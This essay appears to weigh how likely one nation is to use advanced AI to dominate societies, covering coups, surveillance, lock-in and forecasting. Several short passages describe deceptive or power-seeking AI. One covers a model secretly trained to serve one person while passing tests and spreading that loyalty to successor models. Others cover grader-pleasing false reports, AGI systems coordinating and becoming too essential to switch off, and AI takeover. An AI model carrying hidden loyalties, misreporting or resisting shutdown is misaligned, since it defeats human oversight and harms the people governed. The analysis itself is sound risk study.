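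This would not happen to every job at once. AI in 2026 can do much of a tax inspector's paperwork, but no country has robots that could replace a riot squad. Soldiers and police may therefore keep their veto for years after clerks lose theirs.

### Taking over a government from the inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group could exploit this change. The simplest is for a leader to fill the government and army with AI loyal to the leader personally. A president might tell developers to make military AI obey the president's orders, even illegal ones. Soldiers are taught that some orders are unlawful, but these systems could carry out such orders anyway.

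A loyalty hidden in an AI model would be harder to stop. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of them could end up running weapons or ministries. Auditors might miss the loyalty, especially if their own AI was weaker than the one they were examining.

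The paper also warns about exclusive access. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them, so a few people could have AI that is far better at strategy and hacking than anything available to those who might oppose them. If competitors were close behind, that advantage might last only a few months, but that could be long enough for a coup, which can take a single night.

80,000 Hours points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that no single institution today makes all the important decisions. In the United States, for instance, the states run elections and have their own courts and police. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country when everyone else stood aside, and AI could help persuade people to do so.

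Plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it had goals of its own, and they had used it to replace the people who could have switched it off, it could keep the power it had seized for them. This risk should deter careful plotters, though perhaps not desperate ones.

Several defences are available while people still hold most of the jobs. Developers can require several people to approve any change to a model's training, outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties, and courts and legislatures can use AI as capable as the executive's. A government that had already automated its army could abolish these safeguards much more easily.

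### What facial recognition did to protest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control concerns facial recognition, a much simpler technology than superintelligence. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with local security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. They identified these purchases from records of nearly 3 million government contracts.

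The agencies bought more of the AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI worked, because the agencies bought the most in the places with the most unrest.

The researchers got around this problem by using the weather, since conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people gather in the street. For each prefecture, they estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the weather had less effect where the police already had facial recognition.

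An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. If a stormy or sunny spell would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents, it would have led to about six. Where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without AI had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer officers and gave more of the new ones desk jobs, which is a small, early example of a state needing fewer people to keep order.

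The result for AI alone is not very precise, and is statistically significant at the 5 or 10 per cent level depending on what the researchers control for. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so they may have differed in other ways, although controlling for police hiring barely changed the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Fewer protests show a change in outward behaviour, which is the shallowest kind of change, and do not mean that people agreed with the government.

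Government spending on repression also helped fund better technology. Companies that won their first security contract after unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments could buy the same tools.

Language models can extend surveillance from recognizing faces to reading what people write and say. If 100 million adults each wrote or said 10,000 words a day on their phones and computers, their government would need more than 8 million full-time readers, each reading 250 words a minute, to keep up. If a small model could read a million words for 15 cents, it would do the same work for $150,000 a day.

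Finding dissidents is harder than reading messages. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is organising against the government in a country of 100 million adults. A model that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly will flag 9,900 organisers and about a million innocent people. No ordinary police force could investigate them all, and people in a dictatorship owe much of their privacy to this shortage of police. A more capable AI could go back through each suspect's messages, question the suspect's friends under false names, and shorten the list.

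### Running another country's institutions from abroad

If a small state relied on another country's AI to assess taxes, approve loans and interpret radar, that country's government could threaten to switch the system off, or could secretly change how it worked.

A threat to withdraw support can work quickly. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Within a week, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed sharing intelligence. This was a valuable concession from a country at war, but Ukraine kept its government and laws, and Russia did not accept the proposal.

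Withdrawing access from one user also shows others that they could lose it. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself, but the court decided to move to German open-source software. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 gave governments another reason to worry about American suppliers.

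France had already begun to protect itself. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, an AI company in Paris, on French infrastructure. France still depends partly on the United States because Mistral uses American-designed chips. But if the supply of chips stopped, the armed forces could keep running the models they already had, which would give them time that a customer of a foreign cloud service would not have.

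Secret manipulation would be more useful for domination, because the affected society might not know it had anything to resist. For example, the tax system could audit the opposition's donors slightly more often, and the radar system could ignore one type of aircraft. MacArthur governed Japan through Japanese officials who knew whom they were working for, but a ministry that relied on foreign AI might carry out another government's policy without any official realising it.

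The affected state could give the same tax files to two rival suppliers' models and look for a consistent difference. It could also keep in reserve an open-weight model and some staff who still knew how to do the work. These precautions are cheap while the best open models are only months behind. But if a superintelligence were far ahead of every other model, officials might mistake its manipulation for superior judgement and dismiss the other model's answers as errors.

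A large lead would also make switching systems harder. A government might suspect its foreign supplier and still hesitate to give up the system that diagnosed its patients and kept its banks running. With several years' warning it could build an alternative, probably a worse one, but in a crisis it might have only a few days.

### Whether AI would remove the problem of coordination

Fearon is sceptical that intelligence alone can reorganise a society. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for a drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small production questions, and fit the drones into an army. These people want different things, and each knows things the others don't. Getting them to change what they do every day is a different kind of problem from winning at chess or predicting the shape of a protein.

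He supports this with Arrow's theorem, a result from economics. Suppose one ministry ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every plan loses a majority vote to another. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, so even a superintelligence could not find one.

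But one of Arrow's conditions is that there must be no dictator. A ruler who ignores everyone else's ranking can rely on their own, which is consistent, so the theorem limits a tyrant's superintelligence much less than a democracy's. Fearon also mentions a related theorem about the difficulty of getting people to report their preferences honestly, which has the same exception because a dictator does not need to ask people what they prefer.

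The problem of information is more serious. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI inspectors could measure the fields from satellites and would have no careers to protect. Copies of the same model could also share what they found without the rivalries of human departments. But a model that had learned to please whoever graded it might also report false figures.

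Fearon's objection is therefore much weaker once AI has replaced the officials, because it is about organisations made up of people. It still applies to the governed population, since farmers can hide grain and parents can tell their children a different history at home. A ruler could avoid depending on these people's labour, but would still have to deal with them to change their beliefs.

The objection is also strong during the replacement. To automate a tax office, a government needs the office's employees to explain how it really works, including the exceptions nobody has written down. Employees who expect to lose their jobs can leave things out, and if the government is a foreign one, they might consider it their patriotic duty. A leading nation might eventually overcome this resistance, but that could take years, and its rivals might catch up by then.

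### How such regimes have ended

Totalitarian governments have tried to control nearly everything in their citizens' lives, and several of the best-known ones did not last. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, as did China after Mao died. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter he quoted at length on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether people have been lucky.

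Caplan's answer centers on succession. A new leader may not share the old one's convictions, particularly after seeing how much better people live elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that, in his account, news of freer countries gave successors the knowledge and the incentive to change course. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

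AI could remove much of this dilemma. If AI did the research, including reading foreign journals, a regime could isolate its people and its future leaders without falling far behind. Better lie detection could help it promote only true believers. A dying dictator might have an AI enforce his instructions on his successors. But a government would not control a system that could overrule it, so the more completely AI solved the problem of succession, the less sense it would make to say that the nation was in charge.

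AI might also protect a regime whose own officials and soldiers had stopped believing in it. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and thousands of armed police and soldiers let them pass. Obedient machines might have fired on the marchers, and a regime that had such machines would have less need to persuade anyone. Today's AI would not easily persuade people anyway. The regime might end up with a population that obeyed without believing, which would fall short of the extreme scenario.

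Foreign rivals are the hardest of Caplan's limits to remove. A leading nation that controlled only its own territory would still have freer neighbours, unless they had all become dictatorships too. But even without AI, nuclear weapons already make it very dangerous to overthrow some regimes from outside.

North Korea is evidence that totalitarian government can last for generations. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, passed power from father to son twice, and stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Its rule has lasted much longer than the thirty years the extreme scenario requires, with almost no help from AI. The country has remained poor, but AI might let a rich, technically advanced country keep the same kind of control without becoming poor.

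Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. Part of this disagreement is over definitions, since Caplan's estimate does not require the regime to last for ever.

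### The case for lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could make it possible for lock-in to last perhaps millions of years or more. They do not claim that anyone will necessarily attempt it.

They first argue that a computer can preserve an institution's goals more reliably than people, who forget them, reinterpret them and eventually die. It can store a detailed account of the goals, copy it exactly and repair damage by comparing copies. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of developing a particular error, and the system corrects all copies every year by majority vote. With three copies, a majority would have the error in the same year about three times in 10,000 years. With nine, this would happen about once in 80 million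 years. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently.

Next, the institution would need AGI systems that understood those goals and reliably pursued them. These systems could replace the officials, soldiers and leaders whose changing views might otherwise alter its course. If the institution also had far more power than any rival, it could stop others from overthrowing it, and it could spread its computers widely enough to survive earthquakes and other local disasters.

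People can interpret a text in different ways even when it is copied exactly. Japan, for example, has armed forces, although its constitution appears to forbid them and the wording has never changed. An institution could try to preserve the interpreter too, by storing an AI that understood the rules as their writers did and consulting it in disputes. But eventually a dispute would involve a technology that the writers had never imagined. The AI might then give foolish answers unless it could learn, and learning might cause its views to drift.

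Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in human history, considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it lacked an in-depth technical report. The later paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman fills in many of the steps, but without evidence from an actual institution run by AGI.

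Karnofsky also mentions a critique on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog. Hanson has long argued that large software systems become harder to change as they age, until starting again is easier than changing them. A regime that ran on such software might preserve its goals perfectly but become unable to cope with anything new. The objection is weaker if AGI can rewrite its own software and check that the new version has the same goals, but nobody yet knows how to check that reliably.

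It is far easier for a regime to last thirty years than to last indefinitely. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 55 per cent chance of surviving for thirty years, but only about one chance in 600 million of surviving for a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. The possibility that software will decay or values will drift is therefore a good reason to question permanent lock-in, but it does little to rule out a dictatorship that outlives everyone who remembers life before it.

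Rule over a foreign society also depends on politics in the ruling country. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and, apart from the German occupation, controlled their schools, newspapers and police for about half a century. In early 1991, all three voted for independence by large majorities, and Moscow recognised their independence by September. Machines could have policed the Baltic states for longer than Soviet soldiers did, but only if leaders in Moscow had still wanted to rule them.

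## How probable the extreme scenario is beside the moderate outcomes

The extreme scenario happens only if all five premises hold, so several other outcomes are possible. Nations might stay roughly level in AI, or one might get far ahead and still be unable to dominate anyone. AI might spread slowly enough that everybody has time to adjust. People might gradually lose influence to machines without any government planning it. Many experts have forecast when very capable AI will arrive, but hardly anyone has published a probability that one nation will use it to reshape a society.

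### What would happen if a premise failed

If no nation gains a large lead, the most likely result is several AI powers in rough balance. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, call one version of this "Cold War 2". In this scenario, the United States and China try to deny each other chips and research, but both develop AGI of about the same quality and compete to make other countries dependent on it. Automated drones, submarines and cyberweapons could start a war by accident, but neither government can dictate to the other.

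One nation might instead get far ahead without gaining an irresistible advantage. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would first have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there might be none. Rivals would also try to catch up. CNAS advises the US government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and Chinese officials have presumably considered doing the same. Even a temporary lead could bring lasting benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leading country could file broad patents on an unprecedented scale or shape international regulations in its favour. That might make it rich for decades without giving it any say over another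 country's courts or schools.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warn readers not to adopt their view just because a new model, GPT-5, was disappointing. An impressive model would not refute their view either, because their argument is mainly about how long people take to put a technology to use.

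The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies themselves. They can use a new model on the day they finish it, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research in August suggests that they do. An intelligence explosion could therefore take place inside a few companies while hospitals and courts were still deciding which AI software to use. Slow adoption would delay economic growth and make it harder for AI to reach into institutions, but it might delay hacking or weapons design much less.

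People could also lose influence without anyone deciding to take it from them, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. If companies replaced workers to save money and ministries let AI draft their decisions to save time, people could lose the power that comes from being needed by their governments, even though officials would formally remain in charge. 80,000 Hours points out that the same forces could leave a few people with nearly all the power, or leave everybody with none. The result might change society as much as the extreme scenario would, but, as in the industrial revolution, no government would have directed the change.

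A superintelligence that took power for itself would be a separate extreme outcome. In Pavel and colleagues' scenario, companies and armies rush to deploy AGI systems, which begin to coordinate with one another and become too essential to switch off. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such an AI would not necessarily succeed in taking over. If it did, people in the leading nation would be no better off than people elsewhere, so including this outcome in the chance of domination by one nation would greatly overstate that chance.

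### RAND's eight scenarios and a possible world government

For a RAND report, Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 experts and developed eight scenarios. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor or several led AGI development, and by who gained from it.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
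| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose their eight scenarios for impact, not likelihood, and deliberately included tail risks, so the fact that one nation comes out on top in two of them does not imply a one-in-four chance. They asked interviewees which of several early scenarios, including one in which a single country or alliance predominates, was most likely, but their report gives no count of the answers.

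Neither "The New '90s" nor "Authoritarian Advantage" fully matches the extreme scenario. In "The New '90s", other countries develop AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in using it, and Washington decides who gets access. The name recalls the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had enormous influence but most other countries still chose their own governments. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China sells surveillance technology across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East while unemployment and unrest keep the United States busy at home. Many societies could change profoundly, but mostly because their own rulers had bought Chinese tools.

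The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published another set of scenarios, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which includes the possibility that AI's capabilities level off. If they level off before superintelligence, the extreme scenario cannot happen, though a government could still do great harm with the AI it already had.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a world government without intending to. The project's board would decide what goals to give its AI. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board would then be making decisions for the whole world, even if it decided to give power back.

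How extreme the outcome is depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, how little it needs from outsiders, and who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. If one government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips until it shared its AI. They would find it harder to stop an alliance that included the whole chip supply chain.

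An alliance might therefore be more likely than a single nation to dominate the world. Forethought still thinks the prospect of a world government strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies, because each member could resist if another became authoritarian. It does not argue that such a project would be best overall. Domination by such an alliance would not meet the definition of the extreme scenario, but the difference might not matter to a country outside the alliance.

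### What experts have estimated

No survey or forecasting tournament appears to have asked for the probability of the extreme scenario, but one large study comes fairly close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and change their answers. On average, those who assessed "power centralization" gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and an 11 per cent chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures.

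These figures are high partly because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes "authoritarian lock-in", but also any financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than 0.1 per cent of annual world output. The experts were also assessing the concentration of wealth and power in any group, including companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on the financial threshold because it was easy to quantify. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

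Domination by one nation before the end of 2030 would count as catastrophic power centralisation, so anyone who accepts the 18 per cent figure should put its probability at no more than 18 per cent, and it could be far lower. That limit does not apply after 2030. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why courts, voters and rival powers would fail to correct that concentration of power.

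Other surveys measured concern instead of probability. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, nearly three-quarters thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts about AI in Europe. Of these experts, 55 per cent were especially worried about concentration of power as a threat to democracy, but only 18 per cent expected AI to pose extreme risks within two decades. These answers cannot replace a probability, because someone can be extremely concerned about an outcome they give a 2 per cent chance.

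The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will try to give one nation control of the future. It gives such an attempt a one-quarter chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, in which AI destroys or disempowers humanity. Multiplying these gives about 17 per cent for domination by one nation. The same method gives 25 per cent for a lasting balance between several powers and leaves 58 per cent for catastrophe.

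These numbers are one person's judgement, and the calculation counts every bid for domination that avoids catastrophe as a success, even though the author also describes a secret project that rivals discover and force to share its AI. If half of those bids failed in this way, the estimate would fall to about 8 per cent. A commenter objected that the essay seemed to assume a nation could gain a decisive advantage before AI threatened everyone's survival. The author replied that AI takeover was more likely, and that domination by one nation would require both a large secret lead and a solution to the alignment problem.

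### Why a date for superintelligence is not a probability of domination

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are far more common. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

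According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Expectations have shortened considerably since then, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

These dates do not show how likely one nation is to dominate. Suppose Ana thinks superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 but expects several countries to build it at about the same time. If it arrives, she gives one nation only a 1 per cent chance of dominating. Ben thinks superintelligence has only a 30 per cent chance of arriving this century, but that whoever builds it might overpower everyone else, so he puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent if it arrives. Multiplying each pair of estimates gives an overall probability of 0.9 per cent for Ana and 6 per cent for Ben, although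 Ana expects superintelligence much sooner.

An early arrival of superintelligence could still affect the later premises. Governments would have less time to agree on treaties, and other countries would have less time to prepare backups for the foreign AI they use. The United States also has about seven times China's computing power now and may not keep that advantage for twenty years. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so the two countries might be nearly level if superintelligence arrived suddenly next year. How fast AI improves once it can do its own research probably matters more for domination than the year it gains that ability.

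### Multiplying the premises

One can estimate the chance of the extreme scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its five premises, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. To illustrate with invented numbers, a sceptic might choose 0.3 for lead, 0.5 for control, 0.3 for advantage, 0.4 for reach and 0.3 for use that lasts, which gives about 0.5 per cent. Someone more worried might choose 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, which gives about 11 per cent. The two sets of estimates differ by no more than 0.3 on any premise, but the results differ by a factor of about twenty.

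The same numbers show how much probability each person gives to the alternatives, according to which premise fails first.

| First premise to fail | Sceptic | More worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 70% | 40% |
| Control | 15% | 18% |
| Advantage | 10.5% | 17% |
| Reach | 3% | 8% |
| Use that lasts | 1% | 7% |
| None (the extreme scenario) | 0.5% | 11% |

Both people think the most likely outcome is that no nation gets far ahead. Both also think the extreme scenario is less likely than a failure of control, such as a superintelligence escaping or a company keeping it for its own ends. Even the more worried person gives the extreme scenario only about a one in nine chance, but not all the other outcomes are moderate.

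The domestic version is easier to fulfil because a government already runs many of its own country's institutions. If the sceptic raised the probabilities of advantage and reach to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the probability of this version would be about 3 per cent. A government barely needs a lead over other countries to dominate its own people, and removing that premise would raise the probability to nearly 10 per cent. However, that figure would include countries that were level with their rivals, which the definition of the extreme scenario excludes.

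The extreme scenario is more than 50 per cent likely only if its five premises have an average conditional probability above about 87 per cent, which is hard to defend while rivals are only months behind and several have nuclear weapons. An estimate below one in a million would require an average below about 6 per cent. That looks too low, since governments already control access to AI models and some have kept their own societies under tight control for generations.

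### How an intelligence explosion links the premises

Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer if one event makes several premises more likely.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion. If it happens, each premise has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and if it does not, each has a 20 per cent chance. Within each case, the premises are independent. The overall probability is then

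0.2 × 0.8^5 + 0.8 × 0.2^5 = 0.066

or 6.6 per cent. Taken separately, each premise has an average probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. Multiplying five of these averages gives only 0.3 per cent, about twenty times too little.

The correct conditional probabilities in this example are about 32, 50, 68, 76 and 79 per cent. They rise because each premise that holds makes it more likely that an explosion has happened. A nation that has gained an enormous lead and kept control of its AI is probably in the middle of one, so it has a much better chance of gaining an irresistible advantage than an average nation today.

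Nearly all of the 6.6 per cent comes from the case with an explosion, so the total depends heavily on how likely an explosion is. If that probability were 40 per cent instead of 20, the total would be about 13 per cent. Surveys do not settle the question. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. But Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within about five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

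An explosion might also make control less likely, because it could happen too fast for officials to check whether their AI was obedient. If the chance of control during an explosion were 30 per cent instead of 80, the total would fall from 6.6 per cent to 2.5. That drop would give little reason to feel safer, because much of the lost probability would go to takeover by AI.

### Long chains and vivid stories

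Breaking a prediction into steps can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that an even chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump's win does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, and Silver did not raise the odds for the later stages to reflect this.

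Critics of such chains also point out that each step may happen in several ways. A leading nation could gain an irresistible advantage through weapons, hacking, wealth or other countries' dependence on its AI. If each of these four routes had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 34 per cent. Someone who considered only a disarming nuclear strike would miss most of that probability.

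The extreme scenario still has several requirements, and anyone who objects to multiplying their probabilities has to say which requirements are nearly certain. Estimating each step with wide ranges and conditional probabilities is better than abandoning the steps.

Vivid detail causes the opposite error, because it can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the first group's question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion.

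Forecasts about AI are easily mistaken for firm predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how superhuman AI could arrive, with two endings, and is presented as one of many possible futures. Some readers nevertheless took the title to mean that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at publication, but that their median dates were somewhat later. If someone gave a 20 per cent chance to 2027, 15 to 2028 and 10 each to 2029 and 2030, their most likely year would be 2027, but the cumulative chance would not pass 50 per cent until 2030.

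A story that reads smoothly can also be missing a step. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found seven speakers who made much the same argument. They argued that powerful AI will end up in a few hands, that the people who hold it will use it for surveillance or their own ends, that it will give them unprecedented control over whole populations, and that this control may become permanent. The study's summary of the argument includes no reason why rival states, or soldiers at home, would fail to stop the people who hold the AI.

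### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened, and call those events a reference class. No nation has ever had a superintelligence, so there is no obvious reference class here, and different choices give very different estimates.

The American nuclear monopoly is one possible precedent, and it did not lead to domination, but one case is almost no evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n earlier cases has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next case. With one earlier case, that is 33 per cent. If the class instead consisted of 24 inventions that transformed whole economies, and none had given one nation such power, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

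The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru suggest that the extreme scenario is more probable than the nuclear monopoly implies. Small forces with better weapons and ships overthrew two empires, and Spain then replaced their governments, laws and official religions with its own and ruled for about three centuries. European diseases and local allies were a large part of why the Spanish won, and the defeated peoples kept many of their languages and customs. Even so, the conquests resemble the extreme scenario more than the nuclear monopoly does, at least for a society without nuclear weapons.

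The lack of a good reference class is a reason to be very uncertain about how likely the extreme scenario is, but it doesn't justify assigning it either a very low or a high probability.

### How well people have predicted AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been poor, mostly because people expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When those executives promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

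Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's progress than most, also underestimated it. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses superintelligence as centuries away, but a much weaker reason to expect domination, because mathematics scores are little evidence of whether a government can find submarines or win over a hostile population.

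People who follow AI closely also change their minds often. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable tasks was about 65 per cent as fast as in their own scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the same group (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

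In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up AI research about as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later. They were right to respond to new evidence, but METR's plausible range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasts that can move by more than a year in one quarter are too imprecise to support a confident plan for any particular year.

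Small changes in a question can shift the answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines would be better and cheaper than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to 80,000 Hours. Some delay makes sense because employers might keep human workers after that point, but 69 years is a long time to keep them.

A forecaster would need to understand both AI and international politics to estimate the chance of the extreme scenario. Superforecasters have the best record on world events but were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better on AI, but few have a comparable record of predicting wars, coups or the fall of governments. Nobody has yet shown that they can forecast both well enough to tell a 1 per cent chance of domination from a 5 per cent one.

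## How much weight a small chance of an extreme outcome deserves

Governments have to decide what to do about the extreme scenario even though nobody can tell whether its probability is 1 per cent or 5. Calling it a tail risk suggests treating it the way homeowners treat fire, which will probably never destroy their house but is worth insuring against. Whether that makes sense depends on how bad the outcome would be, what could prevent it and what prevention would cost.

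### What makes something a tail risk

A tail risk is an outcome that is both improbable and extremely harmful. The name refers to the shape of a graph with the amount of harm along the bottom and the probability up the side. If moderate harms were the most likely effects of AI over the next fifty years, the curve would thin out into a tail on the right, where the most extreme harms are.

There is no standard probability below which an outcome counts as a tail risk. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, applies the term to events that should happen only once in a thousand years, a million years or even longer, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses it for a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the cut-off is 5 per cent, which is only a convention, the extreme scenario is a tail risk for someone who gives it a 0.5 per cent chance but not for someone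 who gives it 11 per cent.

The term often combines the claims that the scenario is improbable, that it would be extremely harmful, and that it deserves special attention. A person can accept some of these and reject others. Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races, so someone might consider world domination improbable but not necessarily harmful. Someone else might think it improbable and terrible but not worth much attention, because nothing could prevent it. Nordhaus similarly argues that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroid impacts, they should not affect what a government does, however much damage they would cause.

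### Expected harm and irreversibility

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If a moderate harm has a 30 per cent chance and the extreme scenario has a 1 per cent chance, the extreme scenario has the greater expected harm only if it is more than 30 times as bad. At 0.5 per cent it would have to be more than 60 times as bad, and at 11 per cent more than about 2.7 times as bad.

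Suppose the moderate harm is that 50 million people lose their jobs for two years, which is 100 million person-years of unemployment. If a foreign government dominated a society of 300 million people for thirty years, that would be 9 billion person-years of domination, or 90 times as many. For a country of 5 million people, it would be only 1.5 times as many. These ratios would show how much worse domination is if a year of it were as bad as a year of unemployment, but the two are not equally bad, and people disagree about which is worse.

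A government also has to consider how much it can reduce each risk. If the same money could cut either the chance of the moderate harm from 30 per cent to 29 per cent or the chance of the extreme harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the extreme harm would only need to be more than twice as bad to deserve the money.

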